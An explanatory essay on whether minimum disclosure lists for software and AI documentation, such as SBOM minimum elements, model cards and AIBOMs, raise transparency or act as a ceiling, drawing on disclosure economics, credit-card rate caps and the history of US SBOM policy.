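# Minimum disclosure baselines in AI documentation: do they raise transparency or become a ceiling?

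## What is a minimum disclosure baseline, and when is it a ceiling?

A minimum disclosure baseline, or minimum list, is an agreed or required set of items that every disclosure of a given kind should contain. Makers know things about their products that buyers, regulators and the public do not, and the list sets out which of these things they should share. Governments, industry groups and researchers have drawn up several such lists for software and AI since the late 2010s. Supporters expect a list to make the least open makers disclose more, while critics expect it to become a ceiling, with every maker disclosing only what is listed and the list no longer growing.

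### An ingredients list and a fact sheet

Most programs include components made by other people or companies. An accounting package may include hundreds, and many of those include further components. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory that records what each component is, who made it, which version it is and what contains it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) compares an SBOM to an ingredients list. The current US baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaced a 2021 list from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration.

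When someone finds a security flaw in a component, a hospital that holds SBOMs for its software can search them to see which products need attention. The hospital would also like to conclude that a product is safe from the flaw if its SBOM omits the component, and CISA wants SBOMs thorough enough to support that inference. This explains the interest in a minimum, since an omission is informative only if the reader knows what the supplier should have listed.

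A model card is a structured document describing a model's training, intended uses, evaluation and limitations. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page card with each trained model, and wrote sample cards for a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. Their suggested sections include the uses a model does not suit and its test results for separate groups of people. They had in mind commercial face-analysis systems that made more errors on darker-skinned women, a fault discovered only after companies had deployed the systems.

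An SBOM entry, such as a component's version number, is usually either right or wrong, whereas an entry under "limitations" in a model card can be true and relevant but still useless. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM, or SBOM for AI), which extends the SBOM to models, datasets and other parts of an AI system, contains both kinds of entry. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's (2026) version, for example, includes both a cryptographic hash of the model file and a description of the model's known weaknesses.

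### Required items and binding lists

The word "mandatory" can mean two separate things, depending on whether it describes an item or the whole list. An item is required if a disclosure that lacks it does not count as a proper disclosure, and otherwise it is only recommended. A list is binding if a law, a contract or a regulator obliges anyone to follow it, and otherwise it is voluntary.

A voluntary list can still consist of required items. For example, CISA calls the entries in its list for software bills of materials (SBOMs) "the minimum expected data fields", so an SBOM without them falls short, but the agency also writes that the elements "do not create new requirements". Any legal duty comes from elsewhere, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

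Binding disclosure lists for AI have so far mainly covered training data. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for that summary, which the Commission intends as "a common minimal baseline". A California statute, AB 2013, also requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets. Model cards, by contrast, are voluntary. Mitchell and colleagues suggested sections that developers could tailor to the model, said the set was not "complete or exhaustive", and added that nobody had to reveal proprietary training techniques.

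Confusion between the two questions has already produced one dispute. In May 2026, the G7 group published its "minimum elements" for AIBOMs and added that they "are not mandatory". Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs in several US government posts, objected in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* that the document "lists potential elements. These aren't the minimum elements." Friedman and Leiserson (2026) then argued in *Driving AI Transparency* that the disclaimer makes it hard for the list to serve as any kind of floor. Dmitry Raidman, co-founder of the software security company Cybeats, took the opposite view in the CyberScoop report, saying that there was now a clear baseline where there had been none.

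The disclaimer alone seems a weak reason to side with Friedman. The G7 group wrote it alongside a statement that the elements create no "requirements, standards, or legislation", which is a point about law, and CISA attaches a similar caveat to its SBOM list. Friedman and Leiserson's other complaint, that entries such as "security controls" are open-ended, is stronger. An entry cannot work as a minimum if no reader can tell when it is missing, whatever its legal status.

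### What can follow when a list arrives

The hope is that a baseline will have a floor effect, where firms that disclosed less than the list start to meet it and firms that disclosed more than the list disclose as much as before or more.

A minimum disclosure baseline has a ceiling effect when it causes firms that disclose more than it requires to cut back or stop improving. Firms may cut back to the baseline because it now defines what a respectable disclosure looks like.

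A list can also become outdated if its items stay the same while the technology changes. The 2021 SBOM minimum elements, for example, were not replaced until July 2026. An outdated list becomes a ceiling only when firms treat it as the limit of what they disclose, rather than adding items of their own.

Finally, firms can fill the fields with empty words. Completeness is the share of listed items that a disclosure fills in, whatever the quality of the answers, while usable content is specific and accurate enough for a reader to act on. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a wide gap between the two in 39 completed copies of the AI FactSheet. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, gives this form of 23 open questions to companies selling AI to the public sector. Vendors mostly gave relevant and coherent answers. On training data,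 however, 22 of the 39 received the lowest of three scores, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods" or "tens of thousands of images", and 21 reported no performance results. The coalition's own review mainly checks whether the form is complete.

Some of that shortfall may reflect strict marking, because the researchers scored the forms against a general transparency rubric that the FactSheet's drafters did not write. But "collected with proprietary methods" would fail almost any test of usable content. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AIBOMs generated for models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Fields for a model's primary purpose and supplier were present in 99.99% of the files, but meaningful descriptions were largely missing. The near-perfect presence of those fields is probably due more to the software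 that generated the files than to the developers' care.

Making a baseline legally binding does not ensure useful disclosure. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that companies may answer a mandate with "technically compliant but low-quality disclosures", such as describing their sources as publicly available online content. An honest "unknown" is more useful than such padding. CISA wants SBOM authors to state whether they lack a piece of information or are withholding it. Either answer gives the reader something to act on, although a count of filled fields would not distinguish it from padding.

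The ceiling described so far is one of behaviour, in which firms are free to disclose more but do not. A legal ceiling exists where a higher law stops lower authorities from requiring more, as when a national statute bars states from adding to a national list, which is one form of pre-emption. Firms may still volunteer more. The two kinds of ceiling are easy to confuse because drafters so often disclaim any wish to set a limit. Friedman and Leiserson write that their proposed AIBOM fields "should not be seen as the limit", and the G7 group leaves its list open to expansion. These statements show what the drafters meant, but they are not evidence of how firms behave, since a firm can read "not exhaustive" and still disclose only the listed items.

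### Ten firms and a forty-item list

A constructed example illustrates these outcomes with numbers. Suppose ten firms sell similar AI models, and an outsider could reasonably want to know 100 things about each. Before any list exists, the firms disclose 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 95 of these things, a mean of 39. A regulator then publishes a minimum list of 40 items. For simplicity, assume each firm discloses the listed items before any others.

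| Firm | Before the list | Only the bottom rises | Everyone settles at 40 | Empty words: items counted | Empty words: usable items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| E | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| F | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| G | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| H | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
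| I | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| J | 95 | 95 | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| Mean | 39 | 52.5 | 40 | 52.5 | 39 |
| Share of listed items filled | 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Items beyond the list, all firms | 125 | 125 | 0 | 125 | 125 |

If only firms A to E change, each rising to 40 items, the mean rises from 39 to 52.5. If every firm settles at 40, the mean rises only to 40. In that second case, firms A to E add 135 items and firms G to J withdraw 125, including the 55 that firm J had disclosed beyond the list. The mean almost completely obscures these withdrawals because the additions offset them. The median is even less useful for comparing the two cases, since it is 40 in both.

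Real firms are unlikely to all end up with the same score. Suppose the lowest scores rise to 40 and the four firms above the list fall only halfway towards it. The mean would be about 46, nearly a fifth higher than before. A regulator could truthfully announce that average disclosure had gone up, even though every leading firm had cut back.

In the last two columns, firms A to E write something in each of the 40 boxes but tell the reader nothing new. Counted items average 52.5, the same as in the good outcome, while usable items stay at 39. Somebody therefore has to read the answers to tell the two cases apart.

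The table leaves out freezing because it happens over time. Suppose the lowest disclosures rise as hoped, but five years later the models have changed so much that an outsider would want to know 150 things about each. Firms A to F still disclose their 40 items and meet the list in full, but those items now cover 27% of what the outsider wants to know, down from 40%.

### What evidence could show a ceiling

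To find a ceiling effect, a researcher needs to compare the same firms before and after the list appears. Comparing one year's average with the next is unreliable because firms enter and leave the market. If firms I and J left in the year the list appeared and no other firm changed its documentation, the mean would fall from 39 to about 27 even though the list had not caused the drop. The first measurement also has to predate any public draft, because a firm that adjusts to the draft will show no change when the final version appears. CISA, for example, published a draft of its new SBOM elements in August 2025, eleven months before the final version.

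Following the same firms is still not enough, because leading firms might cut back for reasons unrelated to the list, such as sharper competition or more nervous lawyers. They also need to be compared, over the same period, with similar firms that the list does not cover. If those firms cut back just as much, the list is probably not the cause. This comparison is also the only way to detect a ceiling that stops firms from improving. Firm H, steady at 60 items, looks unaffected by the list, but comparable firms that it does not cover have gone from 60 to 75.

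The researcher must also count disclosed items that are not on the list. That row of the table shows a ceiling most clearly, with 125 items if only the lowest disclosers improve and none if everyone settles at 40. Many studies do not collect this count, since the natural way to check compliance with a 40-item list is to look for those 40 items.

A single snapshot of completeness has none of these parts. In the example, completeness is 100% whether the lower firms disclose more, every firm settles at the list, or the lower firms pad their answers. Most available measurements of AI documentation are of this type. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), for example, describes an automated pipeline that gathers a developer's public documents, has several language models judge how complete they are, and produces a score. Such a tool could supply a good part of the evidence if it were run every year on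 the same developers and also covered items outside its own framework, but a single run can't show whether disclosure is rising or falling. The study by Kuehnert and colleagues has the same limit, even though it assessed quality as well as completeness. A vendor that wrote only "tens of thousands of images" in October 2025 may have published nothing about its data before the FactSheet existed, which would be a small floor effect, or it may have published a detailed account and let it lapse.

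## Why might a minimum list raise disclosure, and why might it hold it down?

The effect of a minimum list depends on what sellers would disclose without it. A well-known argument in economics implies that they would disclose everything, in which case the list would add nothing.

### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that each box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three", but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have mentioned them and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers take "at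 least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gets the price of the worst box that fits the statement, and so does best to give the true number.

Economists call this unravelling. The best of the silent sellers discloses to escape the group's average price, which lowers the average and gives the next best the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derived a similar result, in which buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

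On this argument, the vendors who told US local governments that their training data was "collected with proprietary methods" were in effect admitting that the data was as bad as possible. Presumably they did not expect buyers to take it that way. Grossman says the result requires that a statement cost almost nothing to make and that third parties be able to check it cheaply afterwards. The weight of a diamond meets both conditions, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not, because nobody can check "best" and a patient would need years of medical training to follow the detailed evidence. A model's licence resembles the diamond's weight, while an account of its limitations is closer to the doctor's claim.

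Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion when a firm discloses nothing. *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, an article in the *Journal of Law, Economics, & Organization*, notes that earlier models assumed every customer understands what firms disclose, and that mandatory disclosure has no useful role in those models. The article drops that assumption.

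### A worked example with a cost

Unravelling also fails if disclosure is costly. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia both include such a cost. In Verrecchia's version, which Christina Zhu sets out in a slide presentation, disclosure lowers the firm's value by a "proprietary cost", for instance because rivals learn something useful. The manager therefore withholds everything below some threshold. Buyers no longer assume the worst of a silent firm, because they know that some silent firms are decent ones avoiding the cost.

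Suppose firms sell products whose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it to buyers by spending c = 0.2. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If all firms below some threshold t stay silent, their average quality is t/2, so that is the price they get. A firm at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. With c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.4, and the 60% of firms above it disclose. A firm of quality 0.5 earns 0.3 after paying for disclosure, compared with 0.2 if it stays silent.

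A regulator now adds a very short minimum list: a free, truthful, compulsory label that shows only whether quality is above or below 0.5. Before the label, a firm of quality 0.6 paid 0.2 to disclose because buyers would pay only 0.2 for a silent firm's product. The label now separates it from the worst firms for free, and buyers pay 0.7 for a silent product from the upper half, so the firm stops publishing detail. Within each half, firms face the same trade-off as before, and those within 0.4 of the bottom stay silent. Only firms between 0.4 and 0.5 and between 0.9 and 1 still disclose, which is 20% of the total.

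Expected variance measures how much buyers still do not know, as the average squared gap between a product's quality and buyers' best guess. The gap is zero for firms that disclose. Without the label, expected variance is 0.4³/12, or 0.0053. With the compulsory label there are two silent zones instead of one, so expected variance doubles to 0.0107 and buyers are worse informed.

The result reverses when disclosure is expensive. If c is 0.5 or more, even the best firm gains nothing by disclosing, so no firm discloses before the label is introduced, and the label cuts the variance from 0.083 to 0.021.

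| Cost of detail (c) | Firms disclosing, no label | Variance, no label | Firms disclosing, with label | Variance, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.0007 | 60% | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.0053 | 20% | 0.0107 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.0104 | 0% | 0.0208 |
| 0.315 | 37% | 0.0208 | 0% | 0.0208 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.0427 | 0% | 0.0208 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.0833 | 0% | 0.0208 |

The label does harm when the cost c is below about 0.315 and helps when it is above, because at that point (2c)³/12 equals the 1/48 that remains once the label has ended all voluntary detail. A short list is therefore most useful in a market where firms were already disclosing little.

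Replacing the even spread of quality with another distribution changes the figures, but each band still tends to have silent firms at its bottom. What the label covers matters much more. A label about energy use would not change firms' reasons for publishing error rates, provided that buyers could infer nothing about one from the other.

The coarseness of the label also matters. With four equal bands instead of two, no firm would publish detail at a cost of 0.2, because even the best firm in a band would gain only 0.125. The variance would still be 0.0052, slightly lower than with no label. A detailed enough list can therefore end voluntary disclosure without leaving buyers worse off.

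The answer can change completely if buyers are credulous and treat a silent product as average instead of discounting it. Without the label, only firms above 0.7 disclose, which is 30% of them. With it, buyers treat a silent product as average for its half, and only 10% of firms disclose. The buyers' squared error still falls from 0.044 to 0.016, because the label corrects their worst guesses. A count of voluntary disclosures would show the same kind of decline whether or not buyers discount silence, even though here the label misleads nobody and greatly helps the buyers who need it most.

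Losing detail is also not necessarily harmful. In the main example, average spending on disclosure falls from 0.12 to 0.04 per firm, no firm is worse off, and firms between 0.5 and 0.9 gain. Buyers pay what they expect to get, so they break even on average with or without the label. Jovanovic went further, concluding that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, that governments should subsidise sales without disclosure, and that his analysis did not support mandates. The article adds that these results seem to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything.

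That conclusion applies poorly to AI documentation. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model wants to know how it performs on the hospital's own patients, and a price that is fair on average does not make up for buying the wrong model. The economic model also leaves out the patients.

### How a list can raise disclosure

The example held the cost of detail at 0.2, but a list may well lower it. Once many suppliers fill in the same fields, someone writes software to fill them in, and a firm no longer has to invent a format or guess what readers want. With the two-band label, buyers are as well informed as without it if the cost falls to about 0.16, and better informed if it falls further. A saving of about a fifth seems plausible for something like an inventory of software components, most of which a program can compile. But such tools mainly make the listed items cheaper to report, and they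 may do little for a developer who wants to describe something that has no field.

A list also changes what buyers can infer from silence. In Grossman's example, buyers know the seller has counted the apples. A buyer of an AI model often does not know whether the developer ever measured its error rate for, say, older patients, so a developer that stays silent about a poor result looks the same as one that never tested. If disclosure is free, quality is again evenly spread, and half the firms have tested their products but buyers cannot tell which, buyers pay about 0.41 for a silent product, and every tested firm below that level stays silent. If 90% of firms have tested, the figure drops to 0.24. When a list makes testing normal, a purchasing officer can ask for the result and be suspicious if there isn't one, which pushes the market back towards unravelling.

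Whether a minimum list raises disclosure depends on whether it leads firms to run the tests. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* analyses a model in which firms choose whether to find out about the risks of their products. A firm that must publish whatever it knows has a reason not to investigate, whereas under voluntary disclosure it can investigate and keep a bad result quiet. A mandate makes firms disclose more of what they know, but they may know less, and the paper finds that social welfare could be higher without the mandate. A drafter can weaken this effect by requiring firms to run the test, or to state that they did not.

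When developers report the same items, buyers can compare their products, which gives good results more commercial value. If one developer reports error rates by age group and another by country, a buyer cannot use those figures to choose between the two, and neither developer gains much from having done well. If both report the same breakdown, the one with lower error rates can advertise them.

A minimum list can also help employees who want their firm to disclose more. An engineer who wants to publish a model's weaknesses may have to persuade a lawyer who sees only the risks, and "the standard requires it" is a stronger argument than "readers might find it useful". But the list can also give the lawyer a reason to refuse when the engineer proposes an item that is not on it. It is hard to find out which happens more often, because these arguments rarely leave a public record.

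### Crowding out and legal risk

The firm of quality 0.6 that stops publishing detail is a case of crowding out, a fall in voluntary disclosure caused by mandatory or standard disclosure. Theorists disagree about whether this is the usual outcome. Einhorn (2005), in *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that a firm's readiness to volunteer information depends on features of the mandatory regime. Ishikawa (2015), in *The Relationships between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, reports that more firms volunteer information under regulation in Einhorn's model, because the required and voluntary information complement each other. For example, a developer that must publish a high error rate for one group of users has a new reason to explain how it arose and what the company has done about it.

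Ishikawa's own model concerns the precision of voluntary statements. A manager sees the firm's required figures and its press coverage, then decides how much to spend on precision, which investors cannot observe. If the coverage is more flattering than the required figures suggest, the manager picks the vaguest statement available. If it is less flattering, the manager may pay for a precise one. In this model the required figures affect the quality of voluntary statements, which counting the statements would not measure.

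*Voluntary disclosure, mandatory disclosure and the cost of capital*, a study of company reporting, describes the theoretical question as still open. It notes that in other models the answer depends on the purpose of the mandate or on whether one firm's disclosure affects other firms. Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2019) found that unregulated firms disclosed less in the presence of regulated firms' disclosures. By contrast, *Disclosure Substitution* concludes that, within a firm, managers who redact required items are more likely to volunteer information elsewhere.

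Fear of legal trouble can keep firms from disclosing more than the list requires, even if buyers would reward them for it. A firm that volunteers an inaccurate statement may face a misrepresentation claim, but leaving out an item nobody required usually carries much less legal risk. The risk of a claim adds to the cost of disclosing any unlisted item. In the worked example without a label, raising the cost of detail from 0.2 to 0.25 lifts the disclosure threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 and the variance from 0.0053 to 0.0104, nearly as much harm as the label did.

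Firms face much of this legal risk with or without a minimum list. A list adds to the risk only if it widens the gap in risk between listed and unlisted statements, for example if lawyers come to treat the listed items as safe and anything further as a legal risk. Drafters could narrow that gap by protecting voluntary statements that firms make in good faith.

### Credit card rate caps as focal points

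So far each firm has decided alone, by comparing its own costs and benefits. A list might also work as a focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too. The best-known evidence that a legal limit can become a focal point comes from American credit cards.

In the 1980s many US states capped credit card interest rates to protect borrowers, though banks could charge less. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, asked whether banks used the caps as targets, keeping their rates high in parallel without an explicit agreement. The cap was 18% for about 80% of issuers (Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan 2024, *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?*). In an earlier working paper, *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2001) found that well over half of the issuers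 that faced a cap charged exactly the maximum.

Matching the cap proves little by itself, because a bank at 18% might want to charge 20% and be unable to. Knittel and Stango built a statistical model to separate banks held down by a binding cap from banks that matched a cap when competition would have produced a lower rate. They found a significant number of the second kind, and in the 2003 version they call the practice prevalent in the early 1980s. Using bank-level rates for 1979 to 1989, they also found that the gap between card rates and the banks' cost of funds was larger in states with fairly tight caps than in states with none, the opposite of what one would expect if caps had only held rates down.

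Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan add data on roughly 200 banks a year from 1975 to 1982. In 54% of reports, a bank's highest and lowest card rates were both 18%. This clustering could also mean that banks lacked the technology to set different rates for different customers. To test for weak competition, the two economists looked at how banks whose lowest card rate was already below 18% responded to surprise cuts in US interest rates. The cap could not explain these banks' behaviour, and they passed on none of the cuts. On two-year personal loans, which were subject to the same caps, banks passed on about 30% of a surprise cut, and on car loans about 45%. Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan conclude that weak competition explains the stuck card rates, and that neither the caps nor the technology does.

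That comparison seems to be the most useful part of the evidence for anyone designing a disclosure list, because the same legal limit applied to several products and prices stuck at it only where competition was weak. Similarly, the working paper by Knittel and Stango finds that parallel pricing at the cap was more likely in concentrated markets and less likely where the cap was higher, and so laxer. Its later version finds that parallel pricing became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the card market became national.

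A rate cap and a minimum list both set the least that a customer may legally receive, but the parallel has limits. Every bank earns more if all of them stay at 18%, and rivals can easily see a single rate. A developer that publishes more than its rivals may win customers by doing so, and there are many ways to publish more. On the other hand, the worked example included a large group of firms that were better off once they could all stop publishing detail, and a list supplies the visible common standard that disclosure otherwise lacks. The credit card evidence makes a focal-point effect credible for AI documentation, but it does not show that one exists.

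The evidence from other price limits is mixed. *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, describes a study of petrol prices in eight cities in eastern Canada from 1999 to 2007. Prices were higher where provinces had introduced ceilings than in comparison cities in Ontario and Quebec. The researchers suggested that the ceilings may have acted as focal points, but they could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms.

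By contrast, the threat of a stricter rule seems to have lowered credit card rates. In November 1991, US federal lawmakers threatened to cap rates below what issuers were charging. Rates then fell, and Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, found that the larger and more politically visible issuers cut theirs most. When an issuer announced a cut during that period, its share price and its rivals' share prices rose, which suggests that investors thought the cuts would help prevent the cap. If a tougher disclosure list is a credible prospect, firms might similarly disclose more than the current list requires, hoping to show that the tougher one is unnecessary.

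### When everyone has to agree on the list

The examples above treat the list as fixed, but its length depends on who writes it and how they decide. A list written by consensus contains only items that every drafting party accepts, and critics say this reduces it to the lowest common denominator.

In a simple model, seven parties (the number of governments in the G7) consider 100 candidate items, and each party accepts any given item with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An item survives only if all seven accept it, which has a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 0.478. About 48 items survive, although each party accepts about 90. If six of the seven votes were enough, about 85 would survive.

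The number of surviving items depends heavily on the acceptance rate, with 21 surviving at 0.8 and 70 at 0.95. It also depends on whether the parties object to the same things. If each rejects exactly ten items, 90 survive when they all reject the same ten, and only 30 survive when no two reject the same item. Real objections probably overlap a good deal, because several parties will object to an item that exposes trade secrets or is expensive to produce. That overlap makes the list longer than 48 items, but it also means that the missing items are disproportionately those that some producers would rather not disclose. A list of items that nobody minds disclosing is likely to contain much that firms already disclose, and then even perfect compliance would add little.

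The model also leaves out negotiation. Negotiators can trade, accepting an item they mildly dislike in return for one they badly want, but in the model each party votes on each item separately. Parties can also persuade one another. If discussion overcomes half of all objections, the acceptance rate rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and the list grows from 48 items to 70.

Finally, parties agree more readily to non-binding items. If a voluntary list raises the acceptance rate to 0.99, 93 items remain. The longer list loses some force, because a government that would have vetoed a duty can accept a suggestion and then not act on it. Such a list could still lower costs and give buyers something to ask for, but firms that had disclosed very little could continue to do so.

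## Did US federal rules make software makers list their components?

US federal rules never required most software makers to list their components. Starting in 2021, the government published minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM), let each agency decide whether to ask suppliers for one, and separately required suppliers to sign a statement about their security practices. Only medical device makers faced a binding SBOM rule. Researchers have now counted and checked enough SBOMs to partly test whether the voluntary minimum increased disclosure.

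### From an executive order to an optional contract term

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity on 12 May 2021, after attackers had reached federal agencies through a software update from SolarWinds. The order called for guidance on giving purchasers a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the software's components, for each product. It gave the Department of Commerce 60 days to define what an SBOM should contain. The department then published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), which set out seven data fields.

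| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who creates, defines and identifies the component |
| Component name | The name its supplier gave it |
| Version | Which release of the component it is |
| Other unique identifiers | Codes for finding the component in databases |
| Dependency relationship | Which piece of software includes the component |
| Author of SBOM data | Who compiled the entry |
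| Timestamp | When the author compiled it |

The list also covers formats and practices. An SBOM should be in one of three machine-readable formats, of which SPDX and CycloneDX are the most common. It should name at least every component the program uses directly (its top-level dependencies), in enough detail for a reader to trace the components inside those (the transitive dependencies). Authors should mark what they do not know. Commerce asked customers to tolerate occasional honest errors. It also recommended four items beyond the minimum, including each component's licence and cryptographic hash.

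Commerce stated that the list created no new federal requirements. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-22-18. It required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software producers before using certain third-party software. OMB adjusted the scope and deadlines in June 2023 with M-23-16. Producers signed a "Common Form", drawn up by CISA, to confirm that they followed a set of secure development practices. The form does not list the software's components, but OMB let each agency ask for an SBOM if it thought the software critical enough.

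Researchers often describe the order as stricter than it was. Xiao, Kirat and colleagues write in *JBomAudit* that it "mandates that software developers provide" an SBOM. Developers who read it the same way may have provided SBOMs even though the order did not mandate them.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered officials to add the attestation to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing. President Trump withdrew that instruction in June 2025. Many in industry took the withdrawal as a sign that the new administration disliked the form, according to the law firm Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

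The Office of Management and Budget's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05) rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and must write assurance policies that match their own risks. They may continue to use the attestation form, and may adopt contract terms that require a producer to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the SBOM should describe the environment running in production. For further guidance, OMB pointed agencies to the draft of CISA's 2026 list.

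The rules on SBOMs changed little on paper in January 2026, because agencies could already ask for one and still can. The title of ABI Research's *Trump Administration Revokes Biden's Software Self-Attestation Mandate and Curtails Its SBOM Requirements* suggests a larger change than the memorandum's text supports. But agencies may ask for SBOMs less often now that no government-wide policy encourages them to.

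### OMB's reasons and the replies

OMB called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also argued that they distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs and ignored the threat from insecure hardware. Its memorandum, M-26-05, gives no data on costs or security outcomes to support these claims. The hardware argument seems the weakest, because a rule about software does not stop an agency from writing one about hardware. CISA published a framework for hardware bills of materials in 2023, and M-26-05 recommends it.

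Cyber Daily's *Trump administration rescinds ‘unproven and burdensome’ Biden-era secure software initiative* (2026) reports that experts were dismayed by the rescission. Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the attestation was not "especially burdensome", because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the underlying standard anyway. SAFECode's main concern had been that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's Secure Software Development Framework.

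If Lipner is right, the form required little of careful companies, so any gain had to come from careless ones. But companies vouched for themselves, and a careless company could sign the form too. This gives some support to OMB's term "unproven", but none to "burdensome".

OMB's preference for tailored rules also has a drawback. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. A company that sells to ten agencies could now face ten sets of terms and lose some of the benefit of filling in the same fields for everyone.

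### The binding rule for medical devices

In December 2022 Congress took a different approach to medical devices by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers "cyber devices", broadly those that contain software and can connect to the internet. Since March 2023, companies seeking permission to sell such a device have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM covering the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components. The FDA said that from October 2023 it could refuse to accept submissions that lacked the required information.

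The statute does not list the fields. In its guidance, the FDA recommends the baseline that the NTIA's working groups developed, and also asks what support each component's maker still provides and when that support will end. The FDA therefore treated the minimum list as a starting point rather than a ceiling, though this is evidence only about a regulator.

A binding rule like this largely ensures that an SBOM exists, since a company without one risks being unable to sell its device, but it does not ensure that the SBOM is accurate. Companies submit these files to the FDA confidentially, so outside researchers cannot check them as they have checked public SBOMs. This makes the one group of US software makers with a clear legal duty to provide SBOMs one of the hardest to study.

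### How many makers produce an SBOM

Industry surveys report high adoption of software bills of materials (SBOMs). The Linux Foundation found that 90% of 341 organisations were implementing or planning SBOM strategies. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as evidence of wide adoption, but it combines organisations that already have SBOMs with those that only intend to. The Linux Foundation also has an interest in high adoption, because it runs SPDX, one of the two main SBOM formats.

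Counts of public files are far lower. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) found "policy-driven" SBOMs in 152 (0.56%) of 26,823 popular repositories on GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code. The term means that a project made the file for a security or legal purpose, such as tracking vulnerabilities or checking licences, and not necessarily because of a US rule. The researchers excluded test data and files that only described other people's packages, mostly by searching for words such as "test" and "package" in file names, which may have removed some genuine SBOMs. *Wild SBOMs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) collected about 78,000 unique SBOM files from more than 94 million public repositories, or roughly one for every 1,200.

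The surveys and the file counts may both be right, since they cover different groups. Most open-source projects sell nothing to the government, and the attestation requirement did not apply to open-source software that agencies downloaded directly. A commercial supplier can give an SBOM to its customers and keep it from everyone else, as Commerce's 2021 document explicitly allowed. File counts from public repositories are therefore weak evidence about the companies the federal policy targeted.

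The best evidence of change over time comes from Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. In *Software Bills of Materials in Maven Central*, Gamage, Gonzalez Fernandez and colleagues (2025) took a 10% sample of its releases, about 1.4 million, and checked whether each was published with an SBOM.

| Year | Sampled releases with an SBOM |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 7 |
| 2021 | 17 |
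| 2022 | 1,384 |
| 2023 | 2,575 |
| 2024 (to the end of August) | 3,306 |

These releases make up 0.5% of the whole sample and about 1.9% of the sampled releases from 2024. Gamage and colleagues think that the executive order probably had a significant influence on the rise, but the timing also fits other explanations. In December 2021, a severe flaw called Log4Shell became public. It affected Log4j, a logging component that a huge number of Java programs use, and many organisations struggled to find out which of their systems contained it. Java developers therefore had a reason to publish SBOMs from 2022 regardless of the order.

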